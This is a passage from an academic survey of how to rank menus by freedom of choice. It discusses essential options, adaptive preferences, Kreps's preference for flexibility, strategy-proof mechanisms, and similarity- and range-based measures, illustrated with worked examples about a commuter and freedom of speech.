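- {train} beats the three buses by 1 to 0, since only the train is essential.

The buses contribute to freedom in the comparison with the bicycle and the car, but they stop contributing once the train is in the pool. Puppe and Xu prove that their ranking is transitive exactly when essential options satisfy two conditions. First, an essential option must stay essential when we remove other options from the menu. Second, if two options are both essential on some menu, then on any larger menu either both or neither must be essential. The example violates the second condition, because a bus and the bicycle are both essential when they are the only two options, but only the bicycle is essential once we add the train.

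Together, the conditions imply that the options fall into tiers and that a menu's essential options are those from the highest tier represented on it. Sen's example can have this structure, with excellent options in one tier and dreadful ones in another. But reasonable disagreement rarely produces tiers. The bicycle would have to share a tier with the train, since reasonable people differ about which is better, and with the buses for the same reason. The train and the buses would then be in the same tier, although everyone prefers the train to the buses.

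Puppe and Xu point out that the tiers need not match the chooser's own preferences. She may have a definite favourite and still think every possible ordering is reasonable, in which case all options are in one tier and the ranking counts them. They admit that their result has an "impossibility flavor", which they take to suggest that a freedom ranking needs more information than which options are essential. Their ranking does not reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another or how similar the options are. They attribute the neglect of similarity mainly to their axiom that non-essential options never affect a comparison.

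### Preferences and the value of freedom

Carter and van Hees separate the extent of freedom from its value, which lets us say that preferences affect only the value. Defenders of counting can then reply to Sen that someone with three dreadful options has as much freedom of choice as someone with three excellent ones, but that her freedom is worth much less to her. The reply also works well for the journey home from the office. A man who may only hop and a man who may only walk each have one way of getting home, but what Sen calls effective freedom may differ between them because hopping is so much worse.

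But keeping preferences out of the extent of freedom is harder than it seems. Sugden argues, in a passage that Costella draws on, that whether two options differ depends on which of their features are relevant, and that this depends on a person's values. A red car and a blue car may be two options for someone who cares about colour but only one for someone who doesn't. A theorist could fix the descriptions of options without asking what anyone cares about, but the resulting counts would be arbitrary, like counting one trip to Greece as 22 holidays.

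### Ceasing to want what is forbidden

The distinction is more persuasive when people's preferences respond to the restrictions they face. If people are free when they can get what they want, a person can become free by ceasing to want what is forbidden. Some people regard this as a kind of liberation, and Costella mentions Stoics and Buddhists who get rid of their desires. But most philosophers who write about freedom agree with Carter, whom Costella quotes, that calling it freedom "risks masking important forms of oppression".

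Costella calls this the challenge from adaptive preferences, or CAP. Her example is Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, so his menu shrinks from {doctor, farmer} to {farmer}, and he comes to prefer farming. She applies Puppe and Xu's ranking and treats Bob's favourite option in the pool as the only essential one. By his original preferences, the larger menu scores 1 and the smaller scores 0. By his new ones, both menus score 1, because both contain farming. The change in Bob's preferences alone means that the ban no longer counts as a loss of freedom.

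Bossert and colleagues' three rankings above also depend on the size of the menu, but this protects them from the objection only when the person gets no new option in exchange for what he loses. All three place {doctor, farmer} above {farmer}, whatever Bob prefers, because the first menu contains the second. But suppose the government also allows him to become a shepherd, which he likes least. By his original preferences, all three place {doctor, farmer} above {farmer, shepherd}. If he then adapts and prefers farming to everything else, all three treat the two menus as equal.

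Counting reasonable preferences instead of Bob's own avoids the problem, as long as it is still reasonable to want to be a doctor after the ban, but this approach brings back the dispute about what is reasonable. Costella argues that we don't need a list of reasonable preferences if we ask which options help a person express herself. She takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that people express what they care about partly through the alternatives they turn down. In her view, an unchosen option contributes to self-expression when the person can compare it with her favourite option on the menu, is not indifferent between the two, and does not think it worse than her favourite in every respect she cares about.

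Bob's two careers satisfy these conditions even after he adapts. He now prefers farming overall, but he presumably still thinks medicine is better in some respects, such as helping the sick. If both careers are essential, {doctor, farmer} still beats {farmer} by 2 to 1. To support this, Costella reviews several accounts of adaptive preferences, including those of Jon Elster, Luc Bovens and Ben Colburn. On all of them, the person still ranks the options as before on each separate concern, and at most changes how much weight each concern gets.

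The conditions also fit Sen's intuition about dreadful options. The option of being beaten to death adds nothing to a menu that contains a fulfilling life, because it is worse in every respect. Costella considers a counterexample in which a diner finds steak worse in every respect than noodles with tofu but can express his values by refusing the steak. She answers that the steak helps him only because other people eat meat, and would be unlikely to add anything in a society without meat lovers.

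Her defence works for Bob, but it is fairly narrow because she defines adaptation so that he ends up strictly preferring farming. If he only becomes indifferent between the two careers, her second condition implies that medicine adds nothing to his freedom, and the ban again seems not to reduce it.

Costella's choice of essential options doesn't make Puppe and Xu's ranking transitive either. Suppose the commuter cares only about speed and cost, and likes the train best and the car next. The car is faster than the train, the bicycle is cheaper than the train, and the buses are cheaper than the car. All the relevant options then satisfy Costella's conditions, except that the buses are worse than the train in both respects. This gives the same circle as before. Costella uses the ranking mainly as an illustration, so she could replace it, but she would need another way of comparing menus.

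A deeper problem arises when society shapes a person's values as well as the weights she gives them. Costella describes a woman in a conservative society who thinks a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect she cares about. The miniskirt then adds nothing to her self-expression, although Costella accepts that having it available may contribute to her freedom. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation and treats it as a separate challenge that her proposal doesn't solve. That limit is fair, but many people who worry about adapted preferences have exactly such cases in mind. A law against miniskirts would take nothing away from this woman by Costella's measure, even though she would have one fewer option by a simple count.

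## Keeping options open when future preferences are unknown

Foster asked why an option should matter if the chooser never picks it. Jones and Sugden answered that a reasonable person might have picked it. A simpler answer is that the chooser herself might pick it, because she often has to choose a menu before she knows what she will want from it.

This idea is older than the literature on freedom of choice. It goes back to Koopmans's discussion paper *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), published in 1964. The standard treatment is Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), in which a person chooses a menu now and a single option from it later.

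### Kreps's theorem

Kreps starts from the person's own preferences between menus, so in this section A ≽ B means that she likes menu A at least as much as menu B. He places three conditions on these preferences:

- They are complete and transitive.
- If A contains every option in B, then A ≽ B.
- If adding B to A makes no difference, it still makes no difference after A gains other options. In symbols, if A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

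When the list of options is finite, her preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a finite set S of possible later tastes, and a utility U(x, s) for each option x under each taste s, such that she ranks menus by

V(A) = Σ_{s ∈ S} max_{x ∈ A} U(x, s).

To value a menu, we find its best option under each taste and add up the utilities. The person behaves as if she will learn her taste before choosing from the menu. U already includes any probabilities, so if the best option under a taste has utility 10 and the taste has probability ½, it contributes 5 to the sum.

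The third condition is weaker than the axiom behind the indirect-utility ranking, which requires that adding B make no difference whenever A ≽ B. Someone unsure of her tastes has good reason to reject the stronger axiom, since she may slightly prefer the blue car to the train and still want both available. But she should accept Kreps's condition, because if adding B makes no difference, then nothing in B is better than the best of A under any taste she might have, and this remains true when A grows. A person who violates the condition might think that two options are no better than one but that three are better than two.

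The second condition rules out people who want to restrict themselves. A commuter who is trying to get fit might prefer {walking} to {walking, blue car}, because she expects to give in and drive if she has the car. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in this way.

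### The train and the cars again

Suppose the commuter will have one of two tastes next month, each with probability ½. The train has a utility of 10 under the first and 2 under the second. The blue car has utilities of 4 and 9, and the red car has utilities of 4 and 8. The value of a menu is then its *expected indirect utility*, the average utility of its best option across the possible tastes:

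| Menu | Best under first taste | Best under second taste | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {train} | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| {red car} | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| {blue car} | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| {blue car, red car} | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| {train, red car} | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| {train, blue car} | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| {train, blue car, red car} | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The value of the full menu falls by 3 if the train line closes but stays the same if somebody takes away the red car, a difference that counting the options did not show.

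The example violates all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. No-choice indifference fails because {blue car} is worth more than {train}, and strict monotonicity fails because adding the red car to {blue car} adds no value. Independence fails in the way their own example suggested it should. The menus {train} and {red car} tie, but adding the blue car to both makes the first worth 9.5 and the second 6.5.

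The varied menu does better because the train is good under one taste and both cars are good under the other, so having a second car is of little use. This comparison doesn't require measuring how similar the two cars are.

The value of a menu therefore depends entirely on the commuter's possible tastes. Suppose instead that she cares mostly about colour and doesn't know which colour she will want. The blue car has utilities of 10 and 0, the red car 0 and 10, and the train 5 and 5. Then {blue car, red car} is worth 10 and {train, red car} only 7.5. Physical differences between options also add no value by themselves. In the original example, a ferry with utilities of 9 and 2 would add nothing to a menu that already contained the train, even though a ferry is not much like a train.

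If the commuter had to choose before learning her taste, {train, blue car} would be worth only 6.5, the average utility of the blue car. The remaining 3 comes from being able to wait. Economists call this extra value *option value*, a notion that Foster traces to a 1964 paper by Burton Weisbrod.

An option can also be valuable only because a person must choose before she knows her preferences. Foster describes a film fan who sometimes wants dancing and sometimes wants fighting. One film gives her utilities of 5 and −5 in the two moods, another gives −3 and 3, and a third gives 0 in both. If she knows her mood when she chooses, she will never pick the third film. But if she has to choose beforehand and wants to avoid the worst outcomes, she should pick the third. Sen uses this kind of caution to argue that adding the third film improves her menu.

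### Where the tastes and probabilities come from

Foster proposes a ranking that needs no probabilities. A menu offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good under every taste the person might have. In the original example, {train, blue car} ranks above {blue car, red car} because it does better under the first taste and equally well under the second. But the ranking can't compare {train, red car} with {blue car, red car}, the comparison that made counting look wrong, because the train is better under the first taste while the blue car is slightly better than the red one under the second.

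Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 measuring freedom by expected indirect utility, with a given utility function and probability for each taste. As Foster reports, Arrow thought that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", but also that a useful concept of freedom must rank every pair of menus. Arrow's measure ranks {train, red car} above {blue car, red car} as long as the first taste has a probability greater than 1/7. This seems a reasonable way to compare them, since a very small chance of wanting the train arguably shouldn't be enough to put the first menu ahead. Foster also observes that Arrow's ranking of two menus holds for all possible probabilities exactly when the effective freedom ranking agrees with it.

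Counting options is a special case of Arrow's measure. Foster assumes that every preference ordering is equally likely and that the utility of an option is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. The average value of a menu then depends only on its size. With three options and no ties, it is 2 for a menu with one option, 8/3 for a menu with two and 3 for the full menu. These assumptions make the commuter as likely to rank the blue car first, the train second and the red car last as to rank them in any other order. Hardly anyone has tastes like that, and Foster calls the assumptions unrealistic.

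It is harder to say where realistic probabilities would come from. Under Kreps's theorem, we can't infer them from which menus a person prefers. Suppose we halve the probability of the commuter's first taste to ¼ and double all its utilities, then raise the probability of the second to ¾ and multiply its utilities by ⅔. Every menu in the table keeps its value, so we couldn't learn from any choice between menus which description is right. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, criticizes existing models for this and responds by letting the person's choice of menu depend on information she receives.

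Dekel and colleagues consider menus of lotteries instead of menus of sure outcomes, and show that the set of possible later tastes is then essentially unique. Ahn and Sarver combine data on choices between menus with data on what people later choose from them. If a person correctly anticipates her later choices, the two kinds of data together determine how likely and how strong each of her tastes is. Their approach can also identify tastes she overlooked when she chose the menu.

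Kreps's theorem also doesn't show that the person is uncertain about her future tastes. Someone who likes having more options, and ranks menus by the number of options they contain, satisfies all three of his conditions. To represent her preferences, we invent one taste for each option, which gives that option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. Adding up the highest utility available on the menu under each taste then gives the number of options on it. The working paper *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* therefore allows both uncertainty and a liking for options as explanations when people depart from the indirect-utility ranking.

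### What insurance leaves out

If unchosen options matter only because a person might come to want them, as the flexibility theorists hold, then the cars add no value for someone who is certain she will always want the train. Her ranking of menus is then the same as the indirect-utility ranking.

In *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, Sher (2015) gives the example of Ann, who thinks she owes the government loyalty whatever it does. Everyone knows she will therefore never criticize it, so the freedom to do so has no option value for her. Yet it doesn't seem acceptable for the government to take that freedom away.

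Even a small chance that Ann will change her mind gives the freedom some value, but this doesn't explain the intuition very well. On the insurance view, the loss shrinks towards zero as we become more confident that she will stay loyal, whereas the objection to silencing her does not seem to weaken in the same way.

The insurance view also has trouble with good predictions. Imagine an official who always learns the commuter's taste in time and sends her the train ticket or the blue car accordingly. On average she gets a utility of 9.5, exactly what she would get from choosing for herself from {train, blue car}. If freedom is only insurance, she has lost nothing. (Some proposed objectives for AI systems also average over a person's possible goals.)

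Sher solves this by adding a second kind of value, *access value*, which comes from having certain important options available, whether or not the person will ever use them. He assumes that a menu's overall value depends only on its option value and its access value, increases with each of them, and has the same mathematical form as they do. He then proves that the overall value must be a weighted average of the two.

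Formally, the result is the ranking of an imaginary person with a preference for flexibility, who might want to criticize the government even though Ann won't. So Kreps's formula can accommodate intrinsic value, but only if we stop treating the tastes in it as predictions. Somebody then has to judge which freedoms are important and how much weight to give them.

In *Freedom and Social Choice*, Arrow (2006) gives the flexibility interpretation only mild support. That is about right if the interpretation is meant as a complete account of freedom, but it explains very well why the train adds more than a second car.

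### When other people also choose

So far the commuter has had her menu to herself. In practice, what one person can choose often depends on what others do.

Sher compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. The owner can ride to any destination. If the shared bicycle is missing a third of the time, the sharer can either stay at home for certain or choose a destination, with a ⅔ chance of getting there and a ⅓ chance of staying at home. If a trip is worth 9 and staying at home is worth 0, choosing a trip has an expected value of 9 for the owner and 6 for the sharer.

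The bicycle may be missing partly because people keep it in their rooms in case they need it. If they didn't, and the chance that someone else really wanted it at the same time were only 1/6, sharing would give her 7.5. Her freedom differs between the two cases even though the rules about the bicycle are the same. Sher therefore evaluates her *equilibrium menu*, the set of outcomes she can achieve given how everyone else actually behaves.

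Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, develop a similar idea without probabilities. They study rules that select an outcome based on everyone's reported preferences. The rules must be *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting her preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while everyone else's reports stay the same.

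Suppose three commuters must divide a train ticket, a blue car and a red car, one each. The first takes what she likes best, the second picks from the other two, and the third gets what remains. Their menus have three, two and one options, respectively. In a vote between Yes and No, a voter's menu is {Yes, No} if her vote decides the result, and otherwise contains only the winner.

Their main result connects these menus with welfare. Consider two strategy-proof rules, and suppose that a person could rank any outcome that can matter to her above all others. Then she does at least as well under the first rule, whatever anyone's preferences are, if and only if her menu under it always contains her menu under the second.

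A strategy-proof rule gives her the best option on her menu, so if the first rule's menu always contains the second's, she always does at least as well under the first. Conversely, suppose the second rule sometimes offers her an option that the first doesn't. If that option is her favourite, she then gets it under the second rule and something worse under the first, so the first rule isn't always at least as good for her.

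Replacing one strategy-proof rule with another is a *Pareto improvement* (nobody is ever worse off and somebody is sometimes better off) exactly when nobody's menu ever loses an option and somebody's menu sometimes gains one. This equivalence compares rules across all cases, so in a single case a voter can still do well with a small menu. If all the voters agree, for example, each gets what she wants even though none of them could change the result.

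If some preferences can be ruled out, one menu can be better than another without containing it. Suppose a commuter might rank either the train or the blue car first but always ranks walking last. She is then always better off choosing from {train, blue car} than from {walking}.

The result also relies on a weak standard for maximizing freedom. Basteck and Lojkine point out that a dictatorship meets it, because no other rule gives everyone, including the dictator, at least as much freedom and someone more. To compare freedom between people, they count the options on each person's menu.

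They count two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. If she could never care about the colour of her car, the blue and red cars count once. This only partly answers Pattanaik and Xu's worry about similar options, because if she might care about colour even slightly, the cars count as two, and {blue car, red car} ties with {train, red car} again.

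The number of relevant outcomes on a person's menu predicts how well she does when her preferences are random. Suppose four outcomes matter to her and all strict orderings of them are equally likely. With two of the four on her menu, she gets her favourite half the time and gets neither of her top two a sixth of the time. With three, she gets her favourite three quarters of the time and never does worse than her second choice. In general, given what the others report, a larger number means better chances of a highly ranked outcome, and vice versa.

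A related formula holds when other people's preferences are also random, provided the person's own preferences are independent of them. Her expected number of options equals the total number of outcomes that matter to her, multiplied by her chance of getting her favourite. In a majority vote with three voters who each favour Yes or No with equal probability, the other two split half the time, so a voter has 1.5 options on average and gets her favourite with probability ¾. This defence of counting has the same weakness as Foster's special case, because it assumes that every ordering of a person's options is equally likely.

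Basteck and Lojkine measure a person's power over someone else by the outcomes she can bring about for that other person. A rule that gives people more freedom of choice can also give them more power over others. Under *top trading cycles*, each person starts with one object and points to whoever has the object she likes best. People who form a closed loop trade and leave, and the rest point again. Everyone can choose from all the objects if the others' preferences happen to allow it, but one person may also be able to determine which of all the objects another gets. When people choose in a fixed order, nobody can shift anyone else between more than two objects, but those late in the order can never choose from all the objects. With at least four people, no efficient rule that groups cannot manipulate has both advantages.

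Sher's measures start from a probability distribution over preferences, while Basteck and Lojkine's measure applies to one particular set of preferences for the other people. Basteck and Lojkine's measure needs less information and describes the situation a person is actually in, but Sher's can account for how likely the person is to want an option and how much they would gain from it. Sher has also argued that measures based on whether a vote is decisive overstate voters' freedom when there are more than two candidates and voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Basteck and Lojkine avoid this problem by considering only strategy-proof rules, but this excludes nearly all real elections with three or more candidates.

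Some theorists, including Sebastian Bervoets, think a measure of freedom should depend only on the rules and not on anyone's preferences. Basteck and Lojkine reply that a measure that ignores what other people want would capture only formal freedom, and that they still let the preferences of the person whose freedom is being measured vary. This is a good reply, but it makes that person's freedom depend on other people's goodwill. Suppose an employer has the first say over a worker's hours, and the worker decides only when the employer doesn't care. If the employer doesn't care, the worker has a full menu, but a change in the employer's preferences could reduce it to a single option. Basteck and Lojkine would count that possibility as the employer's power over the worker, not as a limit on the worker's present freedom.

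## Counting groups of similar options and measuring their range

Kreps's formula explains why the train adds more than a second car by what the commuter might come to want. Anyone who thinks that freedom doesn't depend on wants needs a different explanation, and the obvious one is that the two cars are alike. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, base a ranking on this idea. In 1990 they had criticized independence for ignoring how similar the options are. Here they add that information in its simplest form, a *similarity relation*, which is a yes-or-no judgement of whether two options are alike. Every option is similar to itself, and if x is similar to y, then y is similar to x.

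### Counting groups

To rank a menu, we divide it into the fewest groups in which all options are similar to one another. The more groups a menu needs, the more freedom it offers. Suppose the two cars are similar and the train is similar to neither. Then {blue car, red car} forms one group, while {train, red car} needs two and ranks higher. The full menu, {train, blue car, red car}, also needs two. If the train line closes, the commuter goes from two groups to one, but if she loses only the red car, she still has two.

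Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, restate the theorem behind this ranking. It covers the same kind of ranking as the 1990 theorem. Such a ranking counts groups if and only if it satisfies three axioms:

- *No-choice indifference*, as before.
- *Monotonicity*: take a menu whose options are all similar to one another. Adding an option that is similar to all of them makes no difference, and adding one that is dissimilar to at least one of them increases freedom.
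- *Composition consistency*: suppose that A ≽ B and C ≽ D, that the options within C are all alike, as are those within D, and that C has no options in common with A, nor D with B. If adding C to A increases the number of groups that A needs, then A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ D, and this ranking is strict if A ≻ B.

Monotonicity is enough to rank the two menus in Pattanaik and Xu's original example. The cars are similar, so {blue car, red car} ∼ {red car}. The train is not similar to the red car, so {train, red car} ≻ {red car}. By transitivity, {train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}.

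Composition consistency deals with menus that already contain dissimilar options. For example, it implies that {train, blue car, red car} ∼ {train, blue car}, so the red car adds nothing. The menus {blue car, red car} and {blue car} tie, and adding either to {train} raises the number of groups from one to two, so the axiom applies in both directions.

A fair objection to this axiom is that it mentions the number of groups, when the theorem is supposed to justify counting them. But the ranking doesn't depend on this exact set of axioms. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, derives it from no-choice indifference, a monotonicity axiom and a composition axiom.

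Grouping similar options removes most of the trouble with copies. Ten cars in slightly different shades of grey count once, so they no longer outrank a train, a bus, a bicycle and a car. Grouping also helps with the two travellers whose ranking reversed when we counted in days. One can spend one to four weeks in Greece, and the other can spend a week in any of five countries. Suppose that two stays in Greece are similar if they differ by at most seven days, and that the five countries are all dissimilar. The stays in Greece then form two groups if we count in whole weeks and three if we count in whole days (7 to 14, 15 to 22 and 23 to 28 days). Three groups are still enough if we count in hours or minutes. The number of groups still depends a little on the unit, but the traveller with five countries has five groups, and so more freedom, whichever of these units we use.

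The ranking depends on who decides which options are similar. Bossert and colleagues suggest relying on objective judgement or social norms, not the chooser's opinion. For instance, two political parties are similar if they differ little on taxes, education, defence and other important issues. This is workable for parties, but it gives the theorist a lot of discretion. If no two options are similar, the ranking is the cardinality ranking, and if all of them are, every menu ties.

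### Chains and thresholds

Nehring and Puppe observe in *Diversity* that, in almost all interesting cases, similarity is not transitive. Under the seven-day rule, for example, a one-week stay in Greece is similar to a two-week stay, and a two-week stay is similar to a three-week stay, but a one-week stay is not similar to a three-week stay.

The three stays therefore need two groups, whether we put the two-week stay with the one-week stay or with the three-week stay. The menu {one week, three weeks} also needs two groups, so adding the two-week stay doesn't increase the number of groups. That is perhaps acceptable, because the two-week stay is close to both of the others.

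The one-week stay adds nothing to {two weeks}, because the two stays are similar. But it adds a whole group to {two weeks, three weeks}, even though the two-week stay that made it redundant is still there. The monotonicity axiom requires this, since one week is dissimilar to three. This result is harder to accept, because one would expect an option to add less as the menu grows. Nehring and Puppe regard that expectation as a fundamental intuition about diversity.

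Any yes-or-no judgement of similarity also needs a threshold, and the ranking ignores how far beyond it two options lie. Van Hees objects that a blue train is more like a red bus than like a glass of red wine. If all three are dissimilar, {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} each need two groups, so they tie. He concludes that the intuitive problem with counting comes back whenever the options are all dissimilar.

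Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If we raise it until the train and the bus count as similar, the menu with the wine ranks higher, but {blue train, red bus} then ties with {blue train}, as if the bus added no choice. No single threshold can rank the menu with the wine above {blue train, red bus} and also rank {blue train, red bus} above {blue train}.

### Range

One way to use more information is to measure how far apart a menu's options are. Klemisch-Ahlert proposed this in 1993, alongside her weighted version of counting. She represents each option as a point whose coordinates measure its features. The *convex hull* of a menu is the smallest convex set that contains all its options. On a line, this is the interval from the lowest option to the highest. On a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

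On her ranking, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if we can shift B and reflect it along the axes so that its hull fits inside A's. Her axioms are that shifting or reflecting a menu doesn't change its freedom, and that adding an option increases freedom if the option lies outside the hull and otherwise makes no difference. For example, if jobs differ in hours and pay, someone who can work either 20 or 40 hours a week gains no freedom from a 30-hour job whose pay is halfway between the two, but does gain from one that pays more than both.

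The ranking is incomplete. If the jobs on one menu differ only in hours and those on another only in pay, neither hull fits inside the other. Klemisch-Ahlert could compare them by allowing rotations, but she chooses not to because hours and pay may not be equally important for freedom.

Her main argument that an option inside the hull adds nothing is that people who choose repeatedly can average their choices. Someone who picks either two kilograms of bread or two kilograms of rice each week can have one of each per week on average, so a mixed basket adds nothing new. She extends the argument to groups of people choosing separately and to people who choose by lottery. She also admits that the separate choices then lose some of their importance, since only totals or expected outcomes matter. This seems a serious drawback. If Bob chooses a career only once, tossing a coin between medicine and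 farming would not give him a career halfway between them.

Rosenbaum (2000), in *On Measuring Freedom*, also understands freedom as the range of actions open to a person. As van Hees describes it, his ranking compares menus by the largest distance between any two of their options. This agrees with Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking when the options lie on a line, but can differ in two dimensions. For example, a menu of two opposite corners of a square has the same largest distance as a menu of all four corners, so the two menus tie under Rosenbaum's ranking. Klemisch-Ahlert ranks the four corners higher because their hull is the whole square, while the hull of the two opposite corners is only a diagonal.

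### The maxi-max criterion

Rosenbaum's ranking only requires knowing which of two pairs of options is further apart, not the numerical distances. Bervoets and Gravel build their theory on such comparisons. They think most biologists would accept that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much. They assume only that we can rank all pairs of options by dissimilarity, and that two different options are always more dissimilar than an option and itself.

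Their *maxi-max criterion* ranks menus by the dissimilarity of their two most dissimilar options. It is the only transitive ranking that satisfies three axioms:

- Menus with two options rank in the same order as the pairs they consist of. A menu with one option counts here as a pair of identical options, so this includes no-choice indifference.
- If A contains every option in B, then A ≽ B.
- Suppose that B, C and D have no options in common. If A ranks at least as high as B ∪ C, B ∪ D and C ∪ D, then it ranks at least as high as B ∪ C ∪ D. The same holds with "higher" in place of "at least as high".

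The proof relies mainly on the third axiom. Suppose the most dissimilar pair in A is at least as dissimilar as any pair in B. By the first axiom, this pair ranks at least as high as every pair in B. By the third axiom, it also ranks at least as high as every menu of three options from B, then every menu of four, and so on up to B itself. Since A contains the pair, the second axiom and transitivity give A ≽ B. If the pair is strictly more dissimilar than every pair in B, the same steps give A ≻ B.

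Bervoets and Gravel illustrate the criterion with four ways of travelling between two cities. They rank the pairs from most to least dissimilar as foot and train, foot and car, bike and train, bike and car, car and train, and foot and bike. The menus with at least two options then rank as follows, with single options below them all:

| Rank | Menus |
|---|---|
| 1 | {foot, train}, {foot, car, train}, {foot, bike, train}, {foot, bike, car, train} |
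| 2 | {foot, car}, {foot, bike, car} |
| 3 | {bike, train}, {bike, car, train} |
| 4 | {bike, car} |
| 5 | {car, train} |
| 6 | {foot, bike} |

Bervoets and Gravel find it reasonable that {foot, train} ranks above {bike, car, train}, because walking and taking the train differ more than any two options on the larger menu. But {foot, train} also ties with the menu of all four options, so by this ranking a traveller who loses both the bike and the car loses no freedom. They call this somewhat counterintuitive.

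The criterion does handle the blue and red cars. If the train is equally unlike both, the result changes when the train is removed but not when the red car is. Its weakness is almost the opposite of group counting's. If the four ways of travelling are all dissimilar, group counting ranks the full menu above {foot, train} by 4 to 2, but it cannot reflect that foot and train are less alike than foot and bike.

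The third axiom causes the tie. It implies that if several small menus each rank below A, they still rank below A when combined. If we summed dissimilarities instead, three pairs with dissimilarities of 5, 3 and 3 would each rank below a pair with a dissimilarity of 7, but together they would rank above it.

### Breaking the ties

Bervoets and Gravel fix this problem by breaking ties lexicographically, much as a dictionary orders words. If the most dissimilar pairs on two menus tie, we compare the second most dissimilar pairs, then the third, and so on. Every menu then ranks above any smaller menu it contains, so the menu with all four ways of travelling ranks above {foot, train}. The 2004 version of their paper also characterizes this ranking, which it calls the lexi-max criterion.

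But the most dissimilar pair still has what they call a veto. A menu of twenty options ranks below {foot, train} if its most dissimilar pair is even slightly less dissimilar than foot and train. The other 189 pairs in the larger menu don't affect the result.

The tie-breaking also rewards near-copies. Suppose the commuter has {train, red car} and can add either a blue car or a bus. The train is equally unlike both cars. The bus runs to a timetable but uses the road, so it is somewhat closer to the train and to the cars than the train is to the cars. The original maxi-max criterion ranks the two additions equally. The lexicographic version ranks the blue car higher, because the blue car and the train form a second pair with the greatest dissimilarity, while every pair that includes the bus is less dissimilar. Anyone who worries that a blue car adds little to a red one would want the opposite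 ranking.

### Leaving out options nobody would choose

Measuring freedom by range also gives too much weight to bizarre or terrible options. Bervoets and Gravel mention being beheaded at dawn. This option is very different from travelling by train, so adding it to {train} would greatly increase freedom under the maxi-max criterion.

They therefore offer a second version, which applies the maxi-max criterion only to options that come first on some reasonable ordering, the same options that Pattanaik and Xu's simpler rule counts. Beheading now adds nothing to {train}. The menu of a blue car and a red car, which tied with the menu of a train and a red car when we only counted such options, now ranks lower, even if a reasonable person could prefer either colour.

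The axiom about combining menus stays the same. The axiom about pairs now applies only if each option in a pair is best for some reasonable person. One menu must rank at least as high as a second only if every option in the second is one that a reasonable person might choose from the first. Under a new axiom, which Bervoets and Gravel take from Pattanaik and Xu, adding options that no reasonable person would choose does not change a menu's ranking.

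Adding an option can now reduce freedom. Suppose all reasonable people prefer driving to taking the train, but disagree about how walking compares with each. Both options on the menu {foot, train} count, and they are the most dissimilar pair in the table. If a car becomes available, no reasonable person would take the train, so only foot and car count. Freedom then falls from the first rank to the second, although the traveller can still do everything she could before. Bervoets and Gravel accept that this limits the usefulness of the ranking, and they make the same criticism of Pattanaik and Xu's simpler rule.

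### Freedom of speech

Van Hees tests the range measure on the opinions that people may express. Suppose opinions lie on a scale from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and consider three societies. The first permits every whole-number position, the second bans only the rightmost position, and the third permits only the two extremes. For the last column of the table, two opinions are similar if they are at most 4 apart.

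| Permitted opinions | Number | Largest distance | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, from −10 to 10 | 21 | 20 | 5 |
| All except 10 | 20 | 19 | 4 |
| Only −10 and 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

If only range matters, the society that permits only the extremes has as much freedom of speech as the one that permits everything. Van Hees finds this odd. According to him, Rosenbaum concedes that the example is a problem and that a measure might also have to include the number of options.

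Klemisch-Ahlert accepts the tie. She thinks free speech depends mainly on the extreme opinions that people are allowed to express, and that permitting ordinary or mixed opinions in between does not increase it. She is more cautious about freedom of movement, which she grants depends somewhat on the number of places a person can go as well as on the boundary of the region.

Her view of speech has some merit, because a government that tolerates the extremes will nearly always tolerate moderates too, so how it treats the extremes is good evidence of how free people are. But this is a fact about governments, and it fails in the case at issue, where moderates are forbidden to speak. Her argument from averaging doesn't help either, since someone who defends the far left on Monday and the far right on Tuesday has not expressed a centrist opinion.

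Van Hees replies with a comparison that is a bigger problem for measuring range than the tie. Many Western countries, like the second society in the table, permit any position except those on the extreme right. By either Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking or Rosenbaum's, people there have less freedom of speech than people who may express only the two extremes. This is very hard to believe, and breaking ties lexicographically doesn't help, because the largest distances, 19 and 20, aren't tied.

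Group counting gives a more plausible order here, but it also produces an odd result. A society that permits only the positions 0 and 5 ties with the one that permits only the extremes, because each has two groups.

It is natural to want both number and range to count, and Klemisch-Ahlert studies three ways of combining them. All three place the fully permissive society above the one with only the extremes, but they disagree about van Hees's comparison:

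- If a menu must do at least as well on both criteria, the second and third societies are incomparable, since one permits more opinions and the other has the greater range.
- If number comes first and range only breaks ties, the second society has more freedom. But three cars in different colours then beat a train and a car.
- If range comes first and number only breaks ties, the society with only the extremes still has more freedom.

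She also considers letting the priority vary with how many options a menu gains and how far outside its old range they lie. That would be closer to how people judge such cases, but she thinks any particular rule would have to be justified by the choice problem at hand. Such a rule would also need more information than a ranking of pairs because, as Nehring and Puppe point out, we have to know how large the differences are to decide whether many moderate ones outweigh one large one.

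## Why graded dissimilarity clashes with the counting axioms

Van Hees measures the differences between options with a *distance function*, which gives each pair of options x and y a number d(x, y) that is higher the more dissimilar they are. As with ordinary distances, d(x, y) equals d(y, x), is zero only when x and y are the same option, and is never greater than d(x, z) + d(z, y) for any third option z.

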